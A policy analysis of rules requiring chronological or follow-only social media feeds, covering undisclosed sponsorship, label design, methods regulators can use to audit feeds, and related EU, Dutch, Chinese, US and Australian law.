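Ershov and colleagues collected more than 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands. They trained a classifier to distinguish labelled sponsored posts from ordinary conversation by their language, then ran it on the unlabelled posts. It classified about 19% of them, some 19 million posts, as sponsored. Only 773,393 posts were labelled as sponsored, so by this estimate 96% of sponsored posts were undisclosed.

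The method assumes that hidden and labelled promotions use similar words. Phrases about entering and winning were among the strongest signs of sponsorship, but an unpaid fan who joins a giveaway may well use them too. Even a cautious version of the classifier put the undisclosed share at 82%. Stricter rules made little difference over the period, with the average brand's undisclosed share falling from 98% to 94%.

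*Turning Trust to Transactions* (Sun, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined 2 million YouTube videos from 2015 to 2024 for affiliate links, which earn the creator a commission when a viewer buys something. Of about 140,000 English-language videos with such links, 54% had no written disclosure and only 12% clearly met the FTC's standard. The study didn't count spoken disclosures.

Sun and colleagues also found that design matters more than guidance. In YouTube's own shopping programme, where the site adds "Earns commission" to product links automatically, 62% of affiliate videos clearly complied in 2024, compared with 13% in an ordinary sample. This is a correlation, and it is partly true by construction because YouTube writes the label itself. The lesson for drafters is that a duty to label works best when the platform handles the transaction and can apply the label itself.

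Promotions that the platform isn't paid to show are rarely labelled, even under the Digital Services Act. In a study by Solarova and colleagues, three test accounts registered to 16- and 17-year-olds saw 237 creator or brand promotions that nobody had paid TikTok to show, and only 14 were labelled. Of the 237, 92% matched the interest the researchers had given the account. The same accounts saw only 28 ads bought from TikTok, and these showed no consistent sign of profiling. TikTok therefore appeared to obey the ban on profiled ads to minors, but its recommender still showed them personalised promotions.

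That result doesn't show that TikTok selects videos because they are promotional. An account that likes every beauty video will get more beauty videos, and many of those sell something. The sample was also small, and an AI model classified the videos, agreeing with human checkers about 90% of the time. A follow-only feed would still cut off much of this material, because the videos arrived through For You, and nobody would have to identify which ones were promotional. It would leave promotion by creators the user follows, whose recommendations people may trust most.

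Time order might also make creators slightly more willing to disclose sponsorships. In a ranked feed, a label that puts off some viewers can lower a post's predicted engagement and so its reach. Ershov and colleagues call the evidence on whether labels reduce engagement mixed. In a chronological feed, a label does not change a post's position in followers' feeds.

### Whether people notice the label

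The evidence is better on what happens without a label than on how many people notice one. Ershov and colleagues showed active Twitter users sponsored posts with the disclosure hashtags removed, and 34% of the users failed to recognise the posts as sponsored. The researchers suspect that influencers leave the label off posts that sound less commercial, so promotions that were never labelled may fool more people. But the survey had no group that saw the posts with their hashtags, so it can't show how much a label helps.

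Solarova and colleagues cite research on children who felt a strong bond with a creator. Disclosure could help these children recognise advertising, but they didn't judge it more critically.

In March 2026, Meta replaced the "Sponsored" label on Instagram with a smaller one, "Ad", and began a small test of the same change on Facebook. The company told Social Media Today that this gave users "a cleaner, simpler experience" while keeping its commitment to transparency. EMARKETER's *Meta's ad disclosure update could trigger new regulatory pressure* suggested that regulators could treat a less noticeable label as deceptive design under the Digital Services Act. The objection is mainly to the label's size, since "Ad" is arguably the plainer word. According to The Keyword, Meta published no data on whether users still recognised the ads.

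A rule that only required "a label" would permit this change and further ones. The Digital Services Act requires "prominent markings" but leaves the technical detail to voluntary standards, which the European Commission must promote under Article 44 (Council of the EU, 2022). A national rule could set a minimum size and contrast for labels, or require platforms to test whether users recognize ads and publish the results.

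### Paying to reach non-followers

A platform may currently recommend a video from a bakery with 200 followers to thousands of strangers. If a rule bars recommended posts, followers may still repost the video, but the dependable way to reach new customers is to buy an ad. The same holds for a new musician or a local campaign group. Banning unpaid recommendations makes the platform's advertising more valuable and favours users who can afford to buy ads.

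Meta already sells a product that fits this demand. Its partnership ads run under a creator's identity, so they look much like the creator's own posts. In November 2026, Meta began letting advertisers compare results by creator, according to its *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026). Brands could also bypass the platform and pay creators with large followings. That would satisfy the source clause, since the followers chose those accounts, but it would also shift spending towards the kind of promotion that most often goes unlabelled.

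It is uncertain how far posters would switch to paid advertising. The large platforms that offer chronological feeds have generally kept a ranked feed beside them, so posters can still reach strangers without paying. Measuring the effect would require figures on advertising purchases by small accounts before and after a country made follow-only feeds the default.

### Would users see more ads?

Several experiments suggest that people spend less time on a chronological feed, which would give the platform fewer chances to show ads. Revenue from the feed is roughly the number of posts viewed times the ads per post times the price per ad. A platform that lost 20% of viewing could make up the revenue by showing 25% more ads per post, such as one for every eight posts instead of one for every ten. A smaller increase might be enough, since scarcer ad slots could sell for higher prices, though a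 ban on personalised ads would push prices down.

The only direct evidence on revenue comes from an internal Facebook test, which Kantrowitz reported from leaked documents in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021). According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), a researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Engagement fell significantly and people hid 50% more posts, but Facebook earned more from them as they scrolled. The most likely explanation is that users scrolled past more posts to find something they wanted and so saw more ads, which could have happened without Facebook raising the number of ads per post.

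The gain may not last. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in late 2024 that people in its tests of unranked feeds used the app "less and less over time", and that their friends then used it less too, according to Social Media Today. Meta has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also wants revenue and has kept ranking. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, which sued Meta over access to its non-profiled feeds, argues that the company steers users to the ranked feed because it can show them more ads there based on their interests and behaviour.

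None of this shows that a platform would add ads in response to a chronological-feed law. Facebook's ad share rose by almost half in 2017 while its feed was ranked, so platforms also raise it for other reasons. A lawmaker worried about this could cap ads at the share users saw before the law took effect, which would at least stop a platform from raising that share to recover the cost of the rule.

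## How a regulator can check compliance

A time-ordered feed displays much of the evidence needed to check it. An inspector who has the posts on a screen, their times and the list of accounts the user follows can tell within minutes whether a post is out of order or comes from an account the user doesn't follow. The check doesn't require agreeing on what counts as harm or reading the platform's code. Supporters of an ordering rule rightly count this as an advantage, but inspectors will find it much harder to detect missing posts or to find out what happens to users they can't observe.

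### A test with known accounts

The basic method is for a regulator or researcher to run test accounts and record what the platform shows them. The regulator opens several accounts and has each follow a fixed list of accounts, some of which post every hour and some once a week. It separately collects the followed accounts' posts, for example from their public profile pages, using a device with no link to the test account. It then records the test account's feed and compares it with the collected posts, counting posts out of order, posts from accounts not on the list, eligible posts that are missing, and paid items without a label.

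The regulator should check the profile pages shortly before and after loading the feed. Suppose the feed is loaded at noon and omits a post from 11:30 that was on its author's profile at both 11:58 and 12:05. The author had not deleted the post, so the platform should explain why it was missing. A post from 11:59 may still have been awaiting delivery, so the test needs the same allowance for delay as the rule.

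A screenshot often isn't precise enough to show whether posts are in chronological order. Many apps show a post's age in whole hours, such as "3h", so two posts published 20 minutes apart can have the same label. Apps may also show the original post's time on a repost when the rule uses the time of the repost. The regulator therefore has to record the data the app receives as well as what it displays.

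A regulator can count posts out of order in two ways. Comparing each post with the next one down is enough to detect a violation, while comparing every pair also shows how serious it is. A feed of 50 posts has 1,225 pairs. If the platform moves the oldest post to the top and changes nothing else, the first count is 1 and the second is 49. If it shuffles the feed at random, about half of the 1,225 pairs will be in the wrong order.

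A regulator can also run some of the accounts that its test accounts follow. It then knows what each one published and when, and that the posts were not spam. It can publish a dull post and a provocative one in the same minute and check whether both appear in the test accounts' feeds. But spam filters are more likely to flag new accounts with few followers, so a missing post from one of them is weaker evidence of a violation than a missing post from an established newspaper.

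### How many sessions to record

Platforms often try out changes on a small share of users, and faults come and go, so a regulator that loads one feed and finds it in order has learned little. Suppose a share p of sessions contains a violation, where a session is one loading of the feed by one account. If the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A regulator that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one must bring that figure down to 0.05, which gives

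n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of sessions with a violation | Sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a fraction p of sessions violate the standard, a regulator needs to check about 3/p sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. Software can easily check this many, since a hundred accounts that each load the feed once a day will record 3,000 sessions in a month. A run of 299 sessions without a violation doesn't prove compliance, but a violation rate of 1% or more would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

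The calculation is valid only if the feed loads are independent. If a platform gives the same 1% of accounts a ranked feed in place of the one they chose, reloading the feed on one account gives the same result every time. Loading it ten times on each of 30 accounts then amounts to 30 independent tests rather than 300, and the chance of catching the violation is only 26%. The regulator would need 299 separate accounts for a 95% chance. For the same reason, a journalist who checks a new feature on five accounts has about a 5% chance of encountering an experiment that covers 1% of users.

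The formula also assumes that the test detects every violation. If the comparison identifies only half of the sessions with missing posts, perhaps because some profile pages failed to load, the number of sessions needed to detect a 1% violation rate rises from 299 to 598.

False violations matter as much as missed ones. If slow delivery or a misread timestamp makes 1% of sessions look faulty on a platform that complies perfectly, then by the same arithmetic, a regulator that records 299 sessions has a 95% chance of finding at least one false violation. The regulator therefore has to repeat any session that fails and look for a pattern before it accuses the platform.

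A rule should distinguish occasional faults from routine violations. If 12 of 1,000 independent sessions contain a real violation, the estimated rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 2.1%. The regulator could compare that interval with a published tolerance. Without one, a strict rule would treat every software bug as a breach, and a vague rule would let platforms excuse any violation as accidental.

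### What outside testing can settle

Each of the rule's five clauses leaves a different amount for the regulator to find out by other means.

| Clause | What test accounts can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether an unpaid post came from an account outside the follow list | Very little |
| Order | Whether the times run from newest to oldest | Whether a time supplied by the platform is correct |
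| Completeness | That a post is missing | Why it is missing |
| Labelling | Whether an item from an unfollowed account lacks a label | Whether a followed creator took money from a brand |
| Persistence | Whether a chosen feed survives a restart, an update or a new phone | Whether it survives for users in a small experiment |

Checking that ads are labelled is easier in a chronological feed than in a ranked one. An unlabelled ad will usually come from an account the user does not follow or appear out of time order, so the regulator can detect the violation without knowing whether anyone paid for the post. The regulator would miss only payments that do not change where a post appears, such as a brand's deal with a creator.

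A regulator can test whether the choice of a chronological feed persists by selecting it, closing the app, and checking again the next day, a month later and after each update. This takes time more than a large sample, since anyone who reopens the app can see a reset of the kind at issue in the Dutch case against Meta.

The claim that compliance is easy to verify is weakest when a regulator checks whether a feed includes every post it should. If a post is missing, the platform can say it was spam, and an outsider can't see the spam score. Paired test accounts partly solve this. If two accounts follow the same author and load their feeds at the same time, but only one receives the post, the cause can't be a filter that treats every follower alike.

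A regulator can learn more from patterns across many missing posts than from any single one. Suppose a published limit allows the platform to drop half of the posts at random for people who follow a great many accounts, as Bluesky does. Of the 20 most-liked posts in a period, about ten should reach such a user's feed. The chance that 15 or more arrive is about 2%, and the chance that all 20 do is about one in a million. A regulator that found all 20 could conclude, without seeing the platform's code, that it was selecting popular posts. This test relies on being able to calculate what random dropping would produce. It works less well for a spam filter, because spam probably gets fewer likes than other posts.

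A platform may also recognise test accounts, which have no real friends, load their feeds at regular hours and may run on simulated phones. It could then serve them a compliant feed and keep ranking posts for everyone else. Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Even an honest platform may treat new or inactive accounts differently from established ones.

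Test accounts also can't show whether a platform correctly identifies minors, because a test account has no true age. A regulator can register an account as a 15-year-old and see which feed it gets, but that tests only what happens after the platform has classed the user as a minor. Under laws like New York's, which depend on age checks, the regulator also needs to know how often those checks misclassify real people. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Australian government's draft online safety law, lists the practical challenges of distinguishing users by age among the concerns the plan may raise.

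### Evidence from users and from the company

A regulator can also collect data from real users, whose accounts have the long history and ordinary habits that test accounts lack. In a data donation, volunteers install a browser extension or share recordings of their feeds. Suppose the regulator records 1,000 sessions from donors and 1,000 from test accounts and finds ten violations, all among the donors. If the platform treated both groups alike, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. But donors' accounts are also older and follow more people, so the regulator would have to rule out those differences as the cause before alleging that the platform had detected the test accounts.

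Donors are volunteers, so they may not represent all users, and browser extensions miss the phone apps where many people do most of their scrolling. A donated feed also contains posts by friends who didn't agree to take part, including posts from private accounts. A well-designed tool can check the order and source clauses while avoiding most of this intrusion. It needs only each post's time, whether the donor follows its author, and whether it has an advertising label, all of which it can determine on the donor's own device. Checking completeness requires much more information, because the tool needs a record of what the donor's friends posted.

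Platforms have resisted projects that collect data donated by users. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. A law that relies on donated data therefore has to protect the people who gather it.

With access to the platform's server logs, a regulator could answer questions that it can't settle from what appears on users' screens. For each session, a log could list every eligible post, the time the platform assigned to it and the reason for leaving any post out. The regulator could then check millions of real sessions instead of relying on a sample to detect a violation rate of 0.1%. To guard against false logs, it could compare the logs of its own test sessions with the recordings it already has. A match would make the entries for other users more believable, although a platform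 that had recognised the test accounts could have kept accurate logs only for them.

Logs are also the most intrusive evidence, since a list of the accounts someone follows and the posts they opened can reveal their religion, health or politics. The regulator can reduce this risk by running its checks on the company's computers and keeping only the totals. It would still have to read a sample of the posts to check disputed spam removals.

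Published source code is weaker evidence of compliance than logs. Bekavac and Mayer found gaps in the code X released, and even with a complete release, a regulator would need proof that the company runs the same version on its servers.

An independent auditor can inspect logs, code and internal tests without making them public. The auditor can also ask engineers why a filter removed a post and rerun the filter to check their answer. The European experience suggests that how useful an audit is depends on the auditor's independence and the standard the auditor applies.

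### Powers in Europe

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must answer the auditor's questions and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommended measures or explain why it won't.

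Audits can be lenient. In Annabell's comparison of audit reports on advertising labels, X passed with nothing more than hashtags. An audit tests whether the platform met the auditor's reading of the law, so a loosely worded duty makes for a weak audit however much data the auditor sees.

Article 38 requires a platform to offer an option not based on profiling, so an auditor can give a positive opinion without checking whether posts appear in chronological order. The auditor has to trace which data about the user reach the ranking system, which is harder to observe from outside than the order of posts. Two test accounts with the same follow list but different viewing histories should get the same non-profiled feed at the same moment. A difference would be evidence of profiling, but a match does not rule it out, because the platform may still be using a trait that the two accounts share.

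Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators access to the data they need to assess compliance, and lets them require a platform to explain how its recommender systems work and how it tests them. Approved researchers can also request internal data, but only to study the act's "systemic risks", such as effects on elections or on minors, and what platforms do about them. A researcher checking whether a feed is in time order would have to connect the question to one of those risks. A separate provision gives researchers access to publicly available data, which is roughly what a test-account study needs from profile pages. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

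The Commission can also inspect a company's premises and order access to its databases and algorithms, so it has the legal means to check server logs. It may not have enough engineers to do so regularly, however, and for a rule as simple as chronological order, a standing set of test accounts would probably be cheaper.

### Powers in Australia

Australia's new law addresses test accounts. The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in September 2026, let the eSafety Commissioner and approved researchers use "sock puppet identities", meaning false identities assumed in order to use an online service. They could open accounts, record what they saw, and test how the service responded to their actions.

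These permissions overrode any other Australian law, contract or policy, so a platform could not use its terms of service to forbid the tests. People who acted in good faith were immune from civil claims. The draft allowed testers to engage with other users only as far as necessary to keep the platform from closing the account. It is unclear whether following someone counts as engaging with them. If it does, the limit would hinder the simplest test of a follow-only feed.

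The draft expressly authorised the Commissioner, but not researchers, to generate material through a sock puppet. The Commissioner could therefore publish posts from one account and see whether they reached another. It is less clear whether a university team could lawfully do the same.

Only employees of Australian universities could become approved researchers, and an ethics committee had to clear their work. These provisions did not protect journalists, campaign groups or foreign academics. The sock-puppet provisions also did not cover people who collect feeds from volunteers, because volunteers use their real identities.

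The draft provided for schemes requiring platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data. It left the kinds of data, the procedures and the privacy safeguards to later rules, and let platforms charge no more than their reasonable costs. The Commissioner had a more immediate power to demand documents and information about compliance, and to question people under oath. Ignoring such a demand was an offence punishable by up to 12 months in prison.

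The bill still included both the test-account powers and the data schemes when the Senate examined it, according to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). Parliament passed the bill on 25 November after the government accepted amendments from the Greens, according to McGuirk's *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The details given here come from the September draft, which the government revised before the bill reached the Senate. Under that draft, the new powers would begin a year after royal assent, so the first official tests are unlikely before late 2027.

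The law also gives users a right to sue and allows fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). Fines that large make the quality of the evidence more important, because a company facing one would contest every timestamp. A regulator would therefore want to preserve the raw recordings it made and let the company rerun the comparison.

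### Comparing a ranked feed with a baseline

These checks all apply to a law that requires a particular order. Cen and colleagues would let platforms keep ranking posts as long as the result stays close to a user's baseline feed, so they needed a different test. Counting mismatched posts would be too strict, because two feeds can contain different posts and still give the user much the same information.

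In one proposed test, an auditor chooses a set of real or invented users and has the platform produce two feeds for each, one from its ranking system and one from the baseline. The auditor shuffles each pair so that the test treats both feeds the same way, fits the same type of statistical model to each feed, and checks whether the two sets of estimates differ too much to have come from the same source. The platform fails if they do for any user. The auditor sees only the two systems' inputs and outputs, so the company can keep its code secret.

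The calculation is easiest to follow with a single property, such as the share of posts about politics. Call the estimated shares a in the ranked feed and b in the baseline, and let each feed contain m posts. At a setting of 5%, the platform fails if

(a − b)² ÷ [b(1 − b)] > (2 ÷ m) × 3.84

or if the same holds with a(1 − a) in the denominator. The number 3.84 is the standard statistical cut-off for one property at that setting. Suppose 20 of the 100 posts in the baseline feed are about politics. If the ranked feed has 31, the left side is 0.0756 and the limit is 0.0768, so the platform passes. With 32 it fails.

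For very long feeds, if both come from the same model, the chance of wrongly detecting a difference is at most the chosen limit. The underlying test is also the most powerful of its kind for such feeds when it covers one property. With several properties, Cen and colleagues promise only an approximation. They also argue that platforms can often pass with little loss of revenue, because the test allows different posts with similar content.

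The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the posts in a feed are independent draws from one distribution, so it ignores their order. A platform could take the baseline's posts, move the most provocative to the top and still pass. The audit therefore tests the mix of content and could not enforce an ordering rule. The default baseline is a random sample of posts from the accounts and pages the user has chosen, although a regulator could substitute a chronological feed.

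The test is also stricter for longer feeds. With 100 posts, the politics share could rise from 20% to 31% without failing the test. With 1,000 posts, it could rise only to 23.5%. A lawmaker who considered an increase of ten percentage points acceptable would have to write that into the rule, because the test measures whether a difference is detectable, not whether it is large enough to matter. The test covers only the properties the auditor chooses, so an auditor who measures political content but not anger will pass a feed whose posts are much angrier than the baseline. Cen and colleagues leave the choice of users, model and setting to others.

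Another weakness is that a platform could behave well on the day of the test. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2024) addresses this with an auditor that follows feeds over time. The paper models each feed as a Markov chain, in which the next item depends only on the present one, and allows the pattern to change from one period to the next. The platform supplies anonymous data on both the feeds it showed and reference feeds built without regard to its own profit.

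The auditor then measures how much the two sets of chains differ and sums the differences over many users. Huleihel and Refael set two thresholds and design the test to pass a platform whose total is below the lower one and fail a platform whose total is above the higher one, with a chosen limit on the probability of error. They also calculate how much data this requires. A platform between the thresholds may pass or fail, but the thresholds at least make the tolerance explicit.

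Huleihel and Refael add up differences across users, whereas the audit by Cen and colleagues protects a hypothetical user whom the feed influences more than anyone else. Huleihel and Refael object that such a user may be unrealistically gullible and set off false alarms, and that hostile accounts could exploit the test. They also think the test would stop ordinary users from changing their opinions gradually. However, their own approach can hide serious effects on a small group. If a platform's ranking drastically changed the feeds of 1% of users and left the rest alone, the average difference would be small.

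Both methods rely on the company to produce the comparison feeds honestly. Where users can already choose a chronological feed, a regulator could rely less on the company by collecting the baseline itself with test accounts. It would still have to trust that those accounts got the same ranking system as real users.

### Checking a duty to reduce harm

A harmful effect is harder to prove than a difference between two feeds. Australia's law mainly requires online services to protect people from harm. The September draft required a company to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", taking into account the likelihood and severity of the harm, what the company knew or should have known, the available remedies, and their cost and effect on privacy. To enforce this duty, a regulator has to show that a risk existed and that the company could reasonably have done more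 about it, whereas under a chronological feed rule it only has to find a post out of order.

The regulator also has to decide which material the rules cover. According to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), the bill listed seriously harmful material but exempted categories such as journalism, public health and academic research. A test account can record a video about drug use, but somebody has to judge whether the video encourages drug use or explains how to reduce the risks.

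Measuring a feed's effect on harm also requires a much larger sample. If a change to the feed would reduce the share of teenagers who report a particular harm from 10% to 9%, a study would need about 13,500 teenagers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Test accounts can't replace them, because the harms being measured, such as lost sleep or eating disorders, happen to people. The regulator would also have to assign the two feeds at random, or find another way to separate the effect of the feed from the habits of the people who chose it. In practice only the platform can run such an experiment, so the regulator depends on the company for the evidence.

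Regulators can make the task easier by measuring exposure instead of harm. They might register test accounts as 13-year-olds and count the self-harm videos each receives in an hour. This takes far fewer sessions than measuring harm, but a classifier or human reviewers must identify the videos, and both make mistakes. The count also doesn't show how the videos affected viewers.

Regulators can also check a company's own risk assessments. The draft required each service to assess its risks in writing at least once a year, record how effective it expected its safety measures to be and on what basis, and give the assessment to the Commissioner within 30 days of a request. A regulator can easily confirm that the assessment exists, but checking whether its predictions were right is much harder.

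*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the law as passed keeps the annual assessments and will let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. A regulator could check the opt-out with test accounts, but the tests will depend on how the government defines the alternative feed. If the definition doesn't require time order, the regulator could test only where posts come from and whether the opt-out persists.

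## Laws that give all users a choice of feed

None of the main laws and bills that offer every user a choice of feed requires the alternative feed to be in chronological order. Laws in the European Union and China limit the use of personal data in that feed, and a bill in the US Congress would do the same. Australia's plan would limit which accounts may appear in it. Within those limits, a platform can sort the posts as it likes.

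| Law | What the alternative feed must be | Order of posts | Option or default |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | No set type, but users must be able to switch between any options the platform has | Open | Option |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | A feed not based on profiling | Open | Option |
| China's 2022 algorithm rules | A feed that doesn't target personal characteristics, or an off switch | Open | Option |
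| US Filter Bubble Transparency Act (a bill) | A feed that uses only data the user expressly provided for the purpose | Open | Option |
| Australia's My Feed, My Way | Posts from friends and creators the user follows | Open, unless ministerial rules settle it | The user picks the default when notified |

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers all but the smallest online platforms. A platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions. These are the criteria that matter most in choosing what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. The article doesn't expressly require the platform to publish the weight it gives each criterion.

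If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, Article 27(3) requires it to provide a control that lets users select and change their preferred option at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the service where the ranking happens. A medium-sized network with a single ranked feed can therefore comply without building a second one.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide at least one option "not based on profiling" for each of their recommender systems. An app may have separate systems for its main feed, its short videos and its search results, and every one of them needs such an option.

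The act borrows its definition of profiling from the EU's data protection regulation. Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour. Under that definition, a feed can probably use the list of accounts someone follows without profiling them, as long as the platform treats the list as the user's instruction about whose posts to show and infers nothing else from it. Using the list to predict which posts the user would enjoy would be profiling.

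X's Following tab may have become a profiled feed by default when Grok began ranking it. If the ranking draws on the user's history, only the tab's "Most recent" setting could still serve as X's non-profiled alternative.

Article 38 also permits a good deal of engagement ranking. A platform can add up everyone's likes and comments and show all users in a country the same most-discussed posts, because a total across all users isn't a profile of any one of them. A provocative post can still rise to the top of that feed. The incentive Haugen described to the Senate therefore remains, but it is weaker because the platform can no longer choose provocative posts to suit each user.

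### How Meta and TikTok complied

In August 2023, when the act's duties began to apply to them, Meta extended its chronological options and TikTok introduced its chart of popular videos. Meta also offered search results based only on the words a user types.

Both approaches fit the text of Article 38, but a person who turns off personalisation in both apps gets two very different feeds. Meta's version is close to what campaigners for chronological feeds want, while TikTok's resembles a television channel.

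Meta could comply this way because its users already had lists of friends and followed accounts, which many TikTok users lack.

Neither company changed what people saw on opening the app. Article 38 requires an option but doesn't specify a default, so users who did nothing kept the profiled feed. It also doesn't expressly require platforms to keep a user's choice in place, an omission that led to a lawsuit in the Netherlands.

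### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Amsterdam District Court in 2025, using a procedure for urgent cases. It complained that Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding the feeds without profiling and couldn't keep them selected. On Instagram, a user had to tap the app's logo to reach the Following feed, and on Facebook the equivalent was in a menu. Both apps went back to the profiled feed when the user reopened them.

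The court ruled largely for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025. It reasoned that a choice that doesn't last defeats the act's aim of giving people real autonomy and control over how platforms present information to them. It treated the resets as a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from what they would otherwise choose. Article 25 of the act bans interfaces that manipulate users or materially impair their ability to decide freely. The court thus interpreted the act's general provisions as requiring platforms to preserve a user's choice, though Articles 27 and 38 contain no such requirement.

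The judge gave Meta two weeks to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible to Dutch users, and to preserve their choice when they moved to another part of the app or restarted it. The case was urgent because of the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October. The court thought voters should be able to decide freely during the campaign whether a profiling system selected their news.

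If Meta failed to comply, it would have to pay €100,000 a day, up to a maximum of €5 million. That maximum was roughly 20 minutes of Meta's revenue in 2024, when it took in about $164.5 billion. The European Commission can impose far larger fines under the act, up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the Commission and European regulators should handle such questions because separate national court rulings would split the EU's single market. This argument has some merit, since an app that behaves differently in each of 27 countries would be inconvenient to build. But the Commission had left the resets in place for two years, while a small organisation got an order against them within weeks.

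The court's order did not require feeds to be chronological. Meta's non-profiled feeds happened to be, but the company could have complied with a persistent feed of followed accounts sorted by overall popularity. The court also left the default unchanged for people who had never made a choice.

The order also left room for subtler pressure on users, such as making the chronological feed worse. At the launch of Australia's plan in September 2026, a journalist complained that people in the EU who turn off the algorithm get "a very stripped-back version" without instant messaging, according to the Australian Government's transcript. If users have to give up messaging to get a chronological feed, their choice is weak evidence of which feed they prefer.

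### What the European Commission has done since

The Commission has raised Article 38 in cases against two shopping platforms, Temu in October 2024 and Shein in February 2026. Its recent cases against social media companies rely more on a different part of the act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

In January 2026, the Commission widened its investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender systems, including its switch to a Grok-based one. In February, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It suggested that TikTok disable some of these features over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommendations.

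A preliminary finding doesn't settle the law, because the company can reply before the Commission makes a decision. But this one indicates that the Commission considers an option under Article 38 insufficient by itself. TikTok had offered such an option, its popularity chart, since 2023, and the Commission still objected to the feed shown to users who didn't choose it.

The planned Digital Fairness Act, an update of EU consumer law, could go further. In 2025 the Commission consulted on topics for the act, including addictive design and unfair personalisation. In July 2026 it was still preparing the act, and advocacy groups were lobbying over the contents. As a consumer law, the act could regulate defaults directly, but a ban on "unfair personalisation" would again concern data, without specifying the order of posts.

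### China's off switch and the American bill

China adopted a similar duty before the EU. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022 and, unlike Article 38, have no size threshold. Article 17 of the rules requires providers to offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. If a user turns them off, the provider must stop them immediately. Providers must also let users select or delete the tags that describe them in the system.

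The rules don't require posts to appear in time order or come from followed accounts, and the personalised feed can remain the default. Users who turn it off still get a curated feed, because Article 11 requires providers to place content that reflects "mainstream values" prominently on home screens and trending lists. Without personalisation, they may simply see more of what the state wants everyone to see. A follow-only feed would be less exposed to this because the user chooses the accounts in it.

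The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which Senator Thune first introduced in 2019, has a more precise definition than either law. It distinguishes an "opaque algorithm", which ranks using data the user didn't expressly provide for that purpose, from an "input-transparent algorithm", which doesn't. A platform that used an opaque algorithm would have to notify its users and let them switch easily to an input-transparent version.

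The bill also lets the alternative feed use the list of accounts a user follows, because it counts followed profiles and subscribed channels as data the user expressly provided. Search terms and saved preferences count too, but browsing history doesn't. A feed that shows only followed accounts therefore complies, even if it ranks posts by how many people liked them.

The bill exempts smaller companies and leaves the opaque version as the default. In July 2024, the Senate voted 91 to 3 to approve a children's online safety package that included a version of the bill, but the House of Representatives didn't take up the package before that Congress ended.

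### Australia's law and the rules it still needs

Under My Feed, My Way, the plan Albanese and Wells announced for Australia's Digital Duty of Care law, new and existing users will get a notification that lets them choose whether their default feed includes recommendations or shows only the accounts they follow. The choice is for people aged 16 and over because Australia bars younger children from having social media accounts.

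The Australian plan limits which accounts' posts can appear in the feed but doesn't specify their order. Choosing a feed of followed accounts also doesn't by itself determine what information the app collects, as GeekRadar notes. The Australian alternative could therefore rank posts by profiling the user and still comply. TikTok's popularity chart, which is lawful in Europe, would not comply because most of its videos come from accounts the user doesn't follow.

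Press reports have been imprecise on these points. *Social media laws* (Rintoul), like Hutchinson's report, described the follow-only feed as chronological. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported that platforms must let users "turn off algorithms", an even broader description that, taken literally, would include the spam filter.

The law requires online services to provide what Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) calls "user empowerment tools". It does not describe the feed in detail, and it leaves the communications minister to make rules about the tools. The minister's department has opened a consultation on those rules. According to GeekRadar, the consultation describes powers to specify which services must offer the choice of feed and how their controls must work.

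The plan's practical effect depends largely on those two matters. The rules could cover only a handful of large social networks, or they could extend to video services such as YouTube, where people subscribe to channels but mostly watch recommended videos. They could require a switch at the top of the feed or accept one several menus down. They could also require the feed to be complete and, if the minister's powers extend to how the feed sorts posts, to be in time order.

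Wells has announced a 12-month transition for the broader duty of care. The feed choice also depends on rules that have not yet been made, so the vote on 25 November did not add the option to any app.

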